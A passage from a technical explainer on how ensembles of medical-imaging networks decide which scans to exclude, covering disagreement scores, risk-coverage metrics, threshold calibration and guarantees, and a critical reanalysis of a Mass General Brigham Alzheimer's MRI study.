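|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.97, one at 0.30 | 0.903 | 9–1 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.040 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| All at 0.85 | 0.85 | 10–0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.61 | 0 |
| All at 0.50 | 0.50 | tied | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Five at 0.95, five at 0.05 | 0.50 | 5–5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.203 | 1 | 0.71 |

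Requiring an average above 0.9 keeps only the scan on which one network disagrees with the rest. The (10, 10) rule at 0.5 keeps only the scan on which every network outputs 0.85. A limit of 0.1 bits on mutual information keeps the 0.85 scan and also the one on which every network outputs 0.5, which gives no indication of the diagnosis.

A system that uses variance or mutual information therefore needs a second check on confidence. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, added one to a five-network ensemble that judged whether thyroid nodules needed a needle biopsy. Their rule first sends every image with high mutual information to a radiologist. For the rest, it suggests no biopsy if the averaged probability of cancer is low, recommends one if it is high, and sends the images in between to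 the radiologist. The first check was set to pass about 80% of images. Together, the two checks sent 31% of all images to the radiologist. The system suggested no biopsy for 14 of the 3,574 images of cancers.

### Does measuring disagreement help?

Sadib and colleagues also compared three scores on the same networks and images, using the area under the risk-coverage curve. This is the error rate on kept images averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The area was 0.0450 for mutual information, 0.0362 for variance and 0.0310 for the highest averaged probability. A single network, ranked by its own confidence, averaged 0.0324. One network's confidence therefore ranked errors better than either measure of disagreement among five networks, and averaging the five networks' probabilities improved the ranking only slightly.

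This agrees with Abe and colleagues' finding that disagreement adds little to confidence. But it concerns errors on familiar images, and a score that predicts those errors poorly could still help spot a new scanner or disease.

Part of the reason may be that mutual information gives extra weight to differences near certainty. Suppose half the members give a nodule a 1% chance of cancer and half give it 11%. The variance is the same as for a split between 45% and 55%, but the mutual information is about five times as high, even though all the predictions in the first case favor a benign nodule and those in the second are divided between benign and cancerous.

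Mutual information and variance still often rank cases in nearly the same order. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared mutual information with the standard deviation, which gives the same ranking as variance because it is the square root of variance. The rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.98, where 1 means identical order, and the study's conclusions were the same with either score.

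Thresholds do not carry over from one ensemble to another. Sadib and colleagues derived mutual information thresholds of only 0.009 to 0.016 bits, far below the running example's 0.20 bits. Their thresholds may be so low because their five networks all started from the same pretrained weights. They also used natural logarithms, which make every value about 31% smaller than in bits, so a developer who copies a published threshold has to check the units.

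### Learning the rule from past errors

All of these rules use a formula that the developer picks in advance. The alternative is to train a small network, called a gate, to predict from the members' outputs when the ensemble will be wrong. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, AAAI 2026) ran ensembles of three or five networks on diagnosed images kept out of training. For each image, it computed one number for the ensemble's confidence and one for its disagreement, and recorded whether the ensemble's diagnosis was wrong. The gate learned to predict these errors from the two numbers. For a new image, the gate estimates the probability of error, and the system abstains if this is above a threshold chosen to balance accuracy against the number of exclusions.

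They report tests on twelve public datasets of X-rays, CT and MRI scans, but name seven and give full results for six. On average, the gate's area under the risk-coverage curve was 68.2% lower than that of a standard ensemble with a fixed confidence threshold. At the thresholds they chose, most of the improvement was in coverage. On a collection of COVID-19 chest X-rays, five networks were 99.7% accurate on the images they kept with either method, but the gate excluded 4.3% of images and the fixed threshold excluded 9.5%.

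One of the largest improvements was on a head CT dataset, where the area fell from 0.0334 to 0.0089 with five networks. The percentages for that dataset are consistent with a test set of only 30 images. If the test set was that size, the fixed threshold kept 25 images and the gate kept 28, with two errors in each group, so the gain was three more correct answers.

The source of the gains is also unclear. The abstract of *DEGRE* describes the disagreement input as variance, but the formula in the paper is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The confidence input is the highest averaged probability. With two classes, such as bleeding or no bleeding, each input determines the other, so the gate gets no information about how far the members differ. Ten networks that all output 0.5 would produce the same inputs as ten split evenly between 0.95 and 0.05. Unless the software used a different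 quantity from the printed formula, the improvement on two-class tasks must come from something else, such as the unequal weights the method allows, or a gate that does not simply treat lower confidence as higher risk.

*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) uses the spread between members, but in a fixed formula. For each class, it divides the average probability by the standard deviation across members and converts the ratio into a weight between 0 and 1. With the formula's adjustable constant set to 1, the even split gets a weight of about 0.65, while ten networks that all give 0.5 get almost exactly 1. The weight is therefore useful only alongside the average.

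Nguyen Hong and colleagues do not describe a test on data from a new hospital. They count some of the excluded images as out-of-distribution but do not explain where those images came from, and they acknowledge that a shift in the data can harm the results. The gate learns from the validation images which confidence levels went with errors, and the same levels may go with many more errors at another hospital. The gate also needs errors to learn from, and an ensemble that is right on 98% of 400 validation images supplies only eight.

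Nor can a gate of this kind detect a confident error that all the members share.

The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Information it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the average | Each member's probabilities | Hides a dissenter behind confident members; excludes mild but complete agreement |
| Vote count | Each member's top class | Keeps unanimous guesses at 0.51; unanimity excludes many correctly read scans |
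| (n, k) minimum | Each member's probabilities, plus choices of $k$ and $p_t$ | One erratic member can veto a scan if $k = n$; ignores a justified dissent if $k < n$ |
| Variance | Each member's probabilities | Keeps scans on which all members are equally unsure |
| Entropy of the average | Averaged probabilities only | Cannot tell shared doubt from a split; same as the average with two classes |
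| Mutual information | Each member's probabilities | Keeps scans on which all members are equally unsure; magnifies small differences near certainty |
| Learned gate | Summary numbers from the ensemble, plus diagnosed scans that include enough errors | Learns what errors look like at one hospital and may misjudge them at another |

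## Setting the threshold and measuring what exclusion gains

Whichever rule a developer chooses, the threshold determines both coverage (the share of scans the system answers) and retained accuracy (how often those answers are right). Comparing filters therefore requires measuring both at many thresholds.

### The risk-coverage curve

To draw a risk-coverage curve, a developer runs the ensemble on diagnosed scans and sorts them from most to least trusted, for example by rising disagreement score. The system keeps the first scan, then the first two, and so on until it keeps them all. At each step the developer plots the error rate on the kept scans against coverage. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the ensemble misreads the $i$-th scan in this order and 0 if it reads it correctly. With $k$ scans kept, the error rate is

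$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

The area under this curve (AURC), used in the previous section to compare scores, is the average of $R_k$ over all $N$ steps.

Suppose an ensemble misreads two of ten scans. Score A ranks the misread scans third and tenth, while score B ranks them fifth and seventh.

| Scans kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
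| Error rate, score A | 0% | 0% | 33% | 25% | 20% | 17% | 14% | 13% | 11% | 20% |
| Error rate, score B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 17% | 29% | 25% | 22% | 20% |

The AURC is 0.153 for score A and 0.132 for score B, so B looks better.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that the AURC gives too much weight to errors near the front of the order. With ten scans, an error in first place adds 29 times as much to the AURC as an error in last place, because it counts at every step and the early steps have few other scans to dilute it. Their alternative, the AUGRC, divides the errors at each step by the total number of scans instead of the number kept:

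$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i\right)$$

An error in first place now counts ten times as much as one in last place. The AUGRC is 0.09 for score A and 0.10 for score B, which reverses the earlier comparison.

Traub and colleagues also show that on a large test set the AUGRC depends on only two things. One is the overall accuracy $a$. The other is the AUROC for failure detection, the chance that the score trusts a random misread scan less than a random correctly read one:

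$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

(With only ten scans, the step-by-step average comes out 0.01 higher than this formula.)

When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. In one case they examined closely, the confident errors that contributed most to the AURC were ambiguous or wrongly labelled photographs. Reference diagnoses contain mistakes too, and a few such mistakes could make a good score look bad under AURC. In the thyroid comparison described earlier, mutual information still came last when Sadib and colleagues used AUGRC.

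Both areas average over thresholds that a hospital would never use. A hospital that has chosen a threshold needs the coverage and error rate at that threshold.

### Random and perfect exclusion

Random exclusion leaves the expected accuracy unchanged at any coverage, so its expected risk-coverage curve is flat. A useful score has to produce a curve below this line.

At the other extreme, a perfect filter would exclude every misread scan before any correctly read one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this as a ceiling. For overall accuracy $a$ and coverage $c$, the best possible retained accuracy is

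$$A_{\text{best}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

If an ensemble is right on 80% of scans, a filter that keeps 90% of them can reach at most 88.9% accuracy on the scans it keeps. If the filter keeps only 70%, the maximum is 100% and random exclusion gives 80%, so a filter that reaches 93% achieves about two-thirds of the possible gain.

Rabanser and Papernot measured how far several methods fell below the ceiling on photographs from 100 classes. Ensembles of five networks came closest. Rescaling a single network's probabilities made them more realistic but barely narrowed the gap, because it left the images in almost the same order. The gap was wider on more heavily corrupted photographs and on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The ensembles averaged their networks' probabilities, so the result supports using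 several networks but does not show that disagreement is the best way to rank scans.

Two filters must also be compared at equal coverage. Suppose an ensemble is 80% accurate on all scans. One filter keeps half the scans, and the ensemble is 95% accurate on those. Another keeps three-quarters, with 90% accuracy. The stricter filter may still be using the worse score, since almost any useful score gives higher accuracy when fewer scans are kept. A fair comparison would tighten the second filter until it also keeps half.

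Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) made this kind of comparison on photographs of the retina in *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*. They took the images that an ensemble had classified as not needing referral for diabetic eye disease, flagged the same percentage with each score, and counted how many flagged images were missed cases. Flagging the images whose average probability was closest to the decision cut-off found more missed cases than flagging those with the highest variance.

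### Correct answers thrown away

Retained accuracy gives no direct information about the scans that a filter excludes, but simple counting does. Every correct answer belongs to either a kept scan or an excluded one. If $A$ is the overall accuracy, $A_{\text{kept}}$ the retained accuracy and $A_{\text{excl}}$ the accuracy the ensemble would have had on the excluded scans, then

$$A = c\,A_{\text{kept}} + (1-c)\,A_{\text{excl}}$$

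The last term is the share of all scans that the ensemble read correctly but the filter excluded. It equals $A - c\,A_{\text{kept}}$, so a reader can calculate it from three commonly reported figures if they all come from the same test set. For the two filters above, it is 32.5% for the stricter one and 12.5% for the looser one, but the stricter filter leaves 2.5 errors per 100 scans instead of 7.5. A doctor can still read the excluded scans correctly, though this takes the doctor's time.

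The identity also shows differences between filters with similar retained accuracies. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained one network on everyday photographs and tested it on 10,000 more, and it misclassified 708 of them. A filter that used entropy kept 84.82% of the images, with an error rate of 2.05%. A filter that also measured how far an image's internal features lay from those typical of its class kept 80.61%, with an error rate of 2.21%.

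| | Errors excluded | Correct answers excluded | Accuracy on excluded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | about 534 | about 984 | 65% |
| Elaborate score | about 530 | about 1,409 | 73% |

The elaborate score discarded about 425 more correct answers and removed no more errors.

### Ways to set the threshold

The simplest method is to choose a round number by hand, as the Mass General Brigham team did with 0.9. This requires no diagnosed scans, but it sets only the minimum score, so the developer has to run tests to learn the coverage and the error rate. An overconfident ensemble may score above 0.9 on nearly every scan.

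Setting the threshold at a percentile controls coverage. A developer who wants to exclude 20% of scans computes disagreement scores for internal validation scans and sets the threshold at the 80th percentile. This again needs no diagnoses, but coverage stays at 80% only while new scans produce similar scores. With Sadib and colleagues' fixed thresholds, 31% of thyroid images went to a radiologist in the original collection and 84% in another. A hospital can recompute the percentile on its own scans, but the filter will then exclude 20% of them regardless of how many the ensemble misreads.

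Youden's J uses scans on which the developer knows whether the ensemble was right. It is defined as

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

where sensitivity is the share of misread scans that the filter excludes and specificity is the share of correctly read scans that it keeps. The developer picks the threshold with the highest $J$. In the ten-scan example, the highest value is 0.5 for both scores. Score A reaches it by keeping nine scans, one of them misread, and score B by keeping four scans with no errors. $J$ therefore controls neither coverage nor retained error. It also sets a price on errors that the developer may not have intended. If the ensemble misreads 5% of scans, catching one more error raises $J$ as much as wrongly excluding 19 correctly read scans lowers it.

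A statistical bound controls the retained error itself. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask the developer for a maximum error rate on kept images and a probability $\delta$ that the guarantee may fail. Their procedure uses a separate set of labelled images, called a calibration set:

1. Sort the calibration images by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
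2. Count the kept images, $m$, and the errors among them, $r$.
3. Find the error rate $b$ at which a sample of $m$ images would contain $r$ errors or fewer with a probability of only $\delta$. This is the upper bound on the true error rate.
4. If $b$ is below the maximum, try a looser threshold; if not, try a stricter one. Repeat, halving the range each time.

The bound in step 3 is the solution of

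$$\sum_{j=0}^{r}\binom{m}{j}b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

On a collection of small photographs, this method guaranteed an error rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence while keeping 78% of the images. The error rate on fresh test images was 0.92%.

*Conformal risk control* offers a weaker guarantee, which often needs fewer labelled images. It limits the expected error averaged over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a bad threshold. The original theorem, in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), applies only to losses that never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. It doesn't cover the error rate among retained scans, which can rise as the filter tightens. With score A above, keeping three scans instead of nine raises that rate from 11% to 33%.

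*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to such cases by adding a margin for how much the results could change when one calibration example is added or removed. With 1,000 calibration photographs and a target accuracy of 90%, accuracy was just below 90% without the margin and slightly above it with the margin.

A related technique, conformal prediction, gives each scan a set of possible diagnoses that includes the true one with a chosen frequency, say 90%. Some researchers keep only the scans whose set contains a single diagnosis. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, explain why this does not control the error rate among the kept scans. With two possible diagnoses, a system could meet the 90% guarantee by listing both for 90% of scans and only the wrong one for the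 other 10%, so every kept scan would be misdiagnosed.

| Method | What it controls | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | The cut-off value only | None |
| Percentile | Coverage on similar scans | None |
| Youden's J | A balance between excluding errors and keeping correct readings | Diagnosed scans, including enough misread ones |
| Binomial bound | Retained error, with a stated confidence | A diagnosed calibration set |
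| Conformal risk control, extended version | Retained error, averaged over possible calibration sets | A diagnosed calibration set |

### How many diagnosed scans a guarantee needs

Suppose a developer fixes the threshold in advance, runs the filter on diagnosed scans, and finds that the ensemble read every kept scan correctly. If the true error rate were $b$, the chance of $m$ correct readings in a row would be $(1-b)^m$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, the run must be long enough that an ensemble with a 2% error rate would have at most a 5% chance of producing it:

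$$0.98^m \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

The developer therefore needs 149 kept scans without an error. If the filter keeps 30% of scans, the developer must start with about 500 diagnosed scans. One error among the kept scans raises the requirement to 236 kept scans, or nearly 800 diagnosed scans.

Even a good ensemble will often fail this test. If its true error rate is 1%, half the permitted maximum, it has only a 22% chance of reading 149 scans in a row correctly. A developer who expects a few errors needs a much larger calibration set. Looser limits require fewer cases. *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) gives a minimum of 22 error-free cases for an error limit of 10% with 90% confidence.

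Using the same scans to search for a threshold requires more of them, because each threshold tried is another chance to pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds their procedure tries, which is ten for a calibration set of 513 to 1,024 scans. The example then requires 263 error-free kept scans, or about 880 diagnosed scans if 30% are kept.

Gogulapati allowed for 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size. With a 5% error limit, even a run with no errors had to include at least 171 images to pass. No threshold for the elaborate score passed with 250 calibration images. The entropy filter passed with 1,000, and its actual error rate was 2.05%, so a looser threshold would probably have met the limit too.

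A stricter threshold can even reduce the accuracy a developer can guarantee. It leaves fewer scans from which to estimate the error rate, so the bound on that rate widens even if the true rate falls. Mehrtens and colleagues saw this on skin and tissue images, where the guaranteed accuracy dropped once exclusions passed a certain share.

The guarantee also covers only the average over all kept scans, so all the errors allowed under a 2% limit could be missed cancers. Mehrtens and colleagues found this problem in skin images when they used the sets of possible diagnoses described above. The guarantee failed for melanoma but held overall, because results for common moles were better than guaranteed and raised the average.

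### Guarantees at a new hospital

All these calculations assume that the calibration scans and future scans are exchangeable, meaning they come from the same population, as if shuffled together and divided at random. A run of 149 correct readings from one scanner therefore does not support the same guarantee for another. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of brain imaging, lists differences in magnet strength, scanning sequences and patient demographics that routinely break this assumption between centres.

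A change in how common a disease is can push the retained error above the limit. Suppose the ensemble misclassifies 1% of the kept scans from healthy patients and 10% of those from sick patients. If 10% of the kept scans come from sick patients, the retained error is 1.9%, just under a 2% limit. If half do, it is 5.5%, even with the same scanner and ensemble.

Mehrtens and colleagues observed both problems with networks trained to find tumour tissue on slides from three clinics. Their conformal guarantee held on new images from those clinics. It failed at two other clinics, and also when they changed only the proportion of tumour images. Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the guarantee. But the images were small tiles cut from 50 slides, so 1,000 tiles represent far fewer than 1,000 patients.

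In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) estimated how many local cases are needed for recalibration. Their thresholds decide which points in a CT scan belong to an organ, rather than which scans to exclude, but the statistics are similar. They set thresholds on one collection of scans so that the network would miss at most 10% of each organ on average, then applied them to 163 scans from another collection. The network missed more than 10% for seven of the twelve organs. For the duodenum, the share missed rose from 6% to 30%.

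With 25 labelled local scans, the most efficient bound gave usable thresholds for six organs, including the liver and both kidneys. Conformal risk control needed only 10 to 15 scans, but it limits only the average error, which allows more bad individual cases. With 25 calibration scans, it missed more than 10% of the organ in up to 17.4% of cases, compared with at most 1.0% for the stronger guarantee. Adhikary and colleagues call these numbers optimistic because all the local scans came from one site.

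For four organs, including the duodenum and gallbladder, even 100 local scans did not produce a usable threshold. The network could meet the target only by marking so much surrounding tissue that less than half of what it marked was the organ. Recalibration moves the threshold but does not improve the score. A disagreement filter has the same limitation. If its networks agree on many scans that they misread at the new hospital, the only threshold that meets the error limit may exclude nearly every scan.

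Small calibration sets are also unreliable when a hospital calibrates only once. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeatedly calibrated a colon tissue classifier that outputs sets of possible diagnoses. The sets were meant to include the true diagnosis 90% of the time. With ten calibration images, 19% of the calibrations produced sets that included it less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, none did.

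One way to avoid collecting new diagnoses is to reweight the old calibration scans, for instance by counting each child's scan twice if children are twice as common at the new hospital. Reweighting works only if the ensemble is equally accurate on the same kind of scan at both hospitals, and it cannot account for a scanner that is missing from the calibration set.

Another option is to recalibrate on undiagnosed scans from the new source, using the network's own answers as provisional labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) derives guarantees for this method when the change in the images is limited. In its tests on digits and photographs, the method recovered some of the lost reliability but produced longer lists of possible answers. With an ensemble, the provisional labels would be wrong wherever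 all the members misread a scan in the same way, so the calibration would count those errors as correct.

Even diagnosed local scans may include no examples of a rare problem. A disease that appears in one scan in 1,000 would be absent from 86% of random samples of 150 scans. A hospital could therefore meet its error limit even if the ensemble misread every scan from patients with that disease.

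## The Alzheimer's MRI study at Mass General Brigham

In 2023, Leming and colleagues tested their ten-network filter on brain scans that hospitals had taken during ordinary care. Most networks for detecting Alzheimer's disease are trained on research scans, which are cleaner and more uniform. These hospital scans vary in quality and come from many machines, so they are a more realistic test of a filter for unfamiliar scans.

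The team trained its networks on 17,076 MRI scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, all from before 2019. One test set came from the same hospital between 2019 and 2021. Two more came from Brigham and Women's Hospital, which belongs to the same group, and another two contained scans that patients had brought from outside hospitals. For each of these two sources, one set held scans from before 2019 and the other held later scans. Each network was small, because larger designs failed to train properly or did worse.

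Leming and colleagues say they chose their threshold of 0.9 arbitrarily, to balance accuracy against the number of scans kept. They also report results at 0.5, which keeps every scan, but not at any threshold in between, so the study gives only two points on each risk-coverage curve.

### Removing age, sex and scanner cues

Alzheimer's patients are mostly old, and brains shrink with age, so a network can get many diagnoses right by estimating age. It can also do so by recognizing the scanner, because the proportion of Alzheimer's patients varies between sites. In the supplement to their preprint, Leming and colleagues list 42 scanning sites in the training data. At one of them, 196 of 294 scans came from Alzheimer's patients. At another, which supplied over a third of all the scans, 958 of 6,426 did. All ten networks could learn such a shortcut and agree because of it.

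The team's remedy was a design named MUCRAN, short for Multi-Confound Regression Adversarial Network. A confound is something other than the disease that tends to go with the diagnosis. Each network has two parts. An encoder reduces the scan to 1,024 numbers, and a regressor uses those numbers to predict the diagnosis along with eleven confounds. Four of these are technical settings of the scan, and the rest are facts about the patient, such as age, sex, marital status and religion. Training alternates between two steps:

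1. Hold the encoder fixed and train the regressor to predict the true diagnosis and the true confounds.
2. Hold the regressor fixed and train the encoder so that the regressor still gets the diagnosis right but gives the same answer on each confound for every patient.

The encoder gradually learns to output numbers that predict the diagnosis but not the patient's age or the scan settings. This seems to have worked, since MUCRAN's AUROC for predicting each confound ended up within about 10% of 0.5, the level expected from guessing. However, a new network trained on the same 1,024 numbers might still detect traces of age in them.

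For comparison, the team trained two other kinds of ensemble with the same layers. The "baseline" networks predicted only the diagnosis. The "confounded" networks predicted the diagnosis and all eleven confounds, and nothing prevented them from using one to predict the other.

### Accuracy and coverage

*Construction of a confounder-free clinical MRI dataset* (Leming, Das and Im, 2022), an earlier study of the same archive, showed that confounds can inflate a network's apparent accuracy. In the 2023 study, the team therefore reported results on each whole test set and on an age-matched sample of patients over 55, with equal numbers of scans from Alzheimer's patients and from others of similar age. The table gives MUCRAN's results, with coverage calculated from the published counts.

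| Test scans | Age-matched: accuracy, all | Kept at 0.9 | Accuracy, kept | Whole set: accuracy, all | Kept at 0.9 | Accuracy, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass General, 2019–21 | 64.9% | 117 of 276 (42%) | 84.6% | 75.8% | 548 of 1,463 (37%) | 92.5% |
| Brigham and Women's, before 2019 | 57.0% | 471 of 2,923 (16%) | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3,721 of 13,303 (28%) | 89.2% |
| Brigham and Women's, from 2019 | 55.3% | 31 of 293 (11%) | 90.3% | 75.2% | 367 of 1,531 (24%) | 93.5% |
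| Outside hospitals, before 2019 | 60.3% | 66 of 315 (21%) | 90.9% | 76.9% | 643 of 1,936 (33%) | 92.1% |
| Outside hospitals, from 2019 | 63.1% | 21 of 141 (15%) | 81.0% | 80.2% | 285 of 681 (42%) | 90.5% |
| All five | 57.9% | 706 of 3,948 (18%) | 79.2% | 73.6% | 5,564 of 18,914 (29%) | 90.2% |

Accuracy rose in every test set, usually by a lot. In the pooled age-matched sample it rose from 57.9%, not much better than chance, to 79.2%, so the average probability helps identify which readings to trust.

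In the age-matched sample, the filter removed about 91% of the ensemble's errors but also about 76% of its correct answers. By the accuracy identity, the ensemble would have been right on about 1,727 of the 3,242 excluded scans, or 53%. That accuracy is nearly useless when the two diagnoses are equally common, so losing those correct answers mattered little. The bigger problem is that the ensemble could give a doctor almost no useful information about four-fifths of the scans in this sample.

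In the whole set, the ensemble would have been right on about 67% of the excluded scans. However, according to Massachusetts General Hospital's press release *Artificial Intelligence Approach May Help Detect Alzheimer's Disease* (2023), 26,892 of the study's 37,995 images came from people without Alzheimer's disease. A program that always answered "healthy" would be right on 71% of a collection with that mix. The press release gives the 90.2% accuracy but omits that it applies to only 29% of the scans.

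The same imbalance makes the 90.2% accuracy hard to interpret. If nine-tenths of the kept scans came from people without the disease, always answering "healthy" would do about as well. The study's tables report only accuracy for Alzheimer's disease, so readers can't tell how many patients with the disease the ensemble missed. The same problem affects the age-matched sample, because a filter can keep more scans from one group than the other even when it starts with equal numbers. *Challenges of implementing computer-aided diagnostic models for neuroimages in a clinical setting* (Leming, Bron and colleagues, 2023), a review published four months after the study, notes that sensitivity and specificity, or AUROC, are better measures than accuracy.

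Age probably explains part of the gap between 90.2% in the whole set and 79.2% in the matched sample. Leming and Im (2025), in *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset*, used the same archive again. Their training patients with dementia had an average age of 64, and the others 39. Some information about age may have remained after the adversarial training. Young, healthy brains may also be easier to recognise, because they seldom look anything like brains with Alzheimer's.

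As a control, the team trained networks to tell male from female brains, since hospital records of sex are nearly always right. Accuracy rose from 85.7% to 96.7% when the filter kept 17,984 of 36,765 scans (49%), and the ensemble would have been right on about 75% of the rest. Leming and colleagues take this as evidence that filtering works especially well when the labels are reliable. The result shows that the method isn't limited to one disease. But sex is also easier to read from these scans than Alzheimer's disease is, so the better result can't be attributed to reliable labels alone.

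### The small samples behind the headline figures

The abstract gives three accuracies for MUCRAN on retained scans, all from the age-matched set from 2019 and later. Two were measured on very few scans. The intervals below are exact binomial intervals, each giving the range of true accuracies that fit the result reasonably well.

| Hospital | Correct readings among kept scans | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
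|---|---|---|---|
| Mass General | 99 of 117 | 84.6% | 77% to 91% |
| Brigham and Women's | 28 of 31 | 90.3% | 74% to 98% |
| Outside hospitals | 17 of 21 | 81.0% | 58% to 95% |

So the study can't show that the ensemble did better at Brigham and Women's than at its home hospital, or worse at the outside ones. The older scans, which the abstract leaves out, provide better evidence. At Brigham and Women's, the filter kept 471 age-matched scans from before 2019, and the ensemble was right on 75.4% of them. Across both periods, it was right on 383 of 502 scans (76%) at Brigham and Women's and 77 of 87 (89%) at the outside hospitals. The team attributes the weaker result to poor image quality and mismatched labels in the older Brigham and Women's records. That may well be right, but nobody rechecked the diagnoses.

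Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat every scan as independent. Massachusetts General Hospital reports 10,804 patients in the study, or about 3.5 images each. An ensemble that misreads one scan of a patient will often misread the others. The 31 scans from Brigham and Women's may come from considerably fewer than 31 people.

A second concern is that some patients may have scans in both the training and test data. Leming and colleagues split the data by hospital and date, but they don't describe any step to prevent this overlap. Someone scanned at Mass General in 2017 and again in 2020 could appear in both sets. This would be a form of data leakage, in which information from the training data makes a test too easy. It would matter most for the home hospital, though patients also move between hospitals in the same group.

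### Three ensembles at unequal coverage

Without exclusion, MUCRAN was no better than the simpler ensembles. In the age-matched sample, all three were 57% to 58% accurate. In the whole set, MUCRAN scored 73.6% and the other two 74.0%. The differences appeared only at the 0.9 threshold.

| Ensemble | Age-matched: coverage | Retained accuracy | Whole set: coverage | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
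| MUCRAN | 18% | 79.2% | 29% | 90.2% |
| Baseline | 31% | 68.4% | 47% | 85.8% |
| Confounded | 37% | 62.0% | 55% | 85.3% |

Leming and colleagues conclude that MUCRAN beat the baseline by 10.8 points in the first sample and 4.4 in the second. But MUCRAN classified far fewer scans than the baseline, so the two were not compared at equal coverage.

The published counts give a rough idea of how the two methods might compare if they kept the same share of scans. To match MUCRAN's coverage in the whole set, the baseline would have to drop the 3,415 kept scans it was least confident about. Its accuracy would then equal MUCRAN's if it had been right on 79% of the dropped scans. That figure is quite believable for borderline scans, since the baseline was right on 86% of the scans it kept and 63% of those it excluded. MUCRAN's advantage in the whole set could therefore disappear.

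The age-matched sample favors MUCRAN more. There the baseline would have to exclude another 532 scans, and it would match MUCRAN's accuracy only if it had been right on at most 54% of them. That is barely above its 53% accuracy on the scans it had already excluded. Some of MUCRAN's advantage is therefore probably real, though likely less than 10.8 points.

In the sex test, the three ensembles happened to keep almost the same share of scans, 48% to 49%. Accuracy on the scans they kept was 96.7% for MUCRAN, 96.1% for the confounded ensemble and 94.7% for the baseline. These gaps are much smaller, although age matters less for telling the sexes apart, so MUCRAN had less to correct.

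The confounded ensemble was also often wrong when its networks agreed. Its average probability exceeded 0.9 on 1,475 age-matched scans, and it was wrong on 38% of them. The networks may have learned the same shortcuts. Adversarial training is meant to remove some of these shortcuts from every network, which may be why MUCRAN was less often confidently wrong.

### Did the filter find unfamiliar scans?

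Leming and colleagues call the kept scans "in-distribution" and treat the excluded ones as out-of-distribution. But no one had independently labelled any scan as familiar or unfamiliar, so the terms only indicate whether a scan's average was above 0.9. A scan might fall below 0.9 because it came from an unfamiliar machine, or because it showed an early, ambiguous case of Alzheimer's on a familiar one. They allow for this at one point by describing the removed scans as "out-of-distribution or intermediary cases".

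The hospital of origin offers a crude substitute for the missing labels. If agreement tracked familiarity, coverage should be highest at Mass General, where the training scans came from. These are the figures for scans from 2019 onwards:

| Test | Mass General | Brigham and Women's | Outside hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, age-matched | 42% | 11% | 15% |
| Alzheimer's, whole set | 37% | 24% | 42% |
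| Sex | 46% | 44% | 50% |

The age-matched figures suggest that the filter recognises unfamiliar scans, but the other two rows don't, since coverage there was highest at the outside hospitals. The patients probably differed between hospitals in age and severity of disease, which could raise or lower coverage. A scan from an outside hospital also isn't necessarily unfamiliar, because the networks had trained on scans from 42 sites. Leming gave a clearer example of unfamiliar scans in Massachusetts General Hospital's press release, where he described a network trained on General Electric scanners that fails on scans from a Siemens machine. Coverage for each make of scanner would have directly tested whether the filter recognises such scans, but the study's tables divide the scans only by hospital and date.

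Two other observations suggest that the filter mostly found difficult scans. It excluded more than half the scans even at the home hospital. It also kept 49% of scans when the question was the patient's sex and 29% when the question was Alzheimer's disease, although both sets came from the same hospitals and periods. How unfamiliar a scan is shouldn't depend much on which question the networks have to answer. (The patients weren't identical, because the sex test used only people from the control group.)

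Leming and Im, from the same team, later filtered scans by distance instead of agreement, measuring how far a scan's internal features lay from those of training scans with the same predicted label. Most test images formed one large cluster, with a much smaller group beyond the cut-off. The network performed better on images inside the cut-off. The two filters aren't directly comparable, because the later work used a different network and a wider range of images. Still, if only a small share of scans from this archive are unusual, unfamiliarity can't account for the 71% that the 2023 filter excluded.

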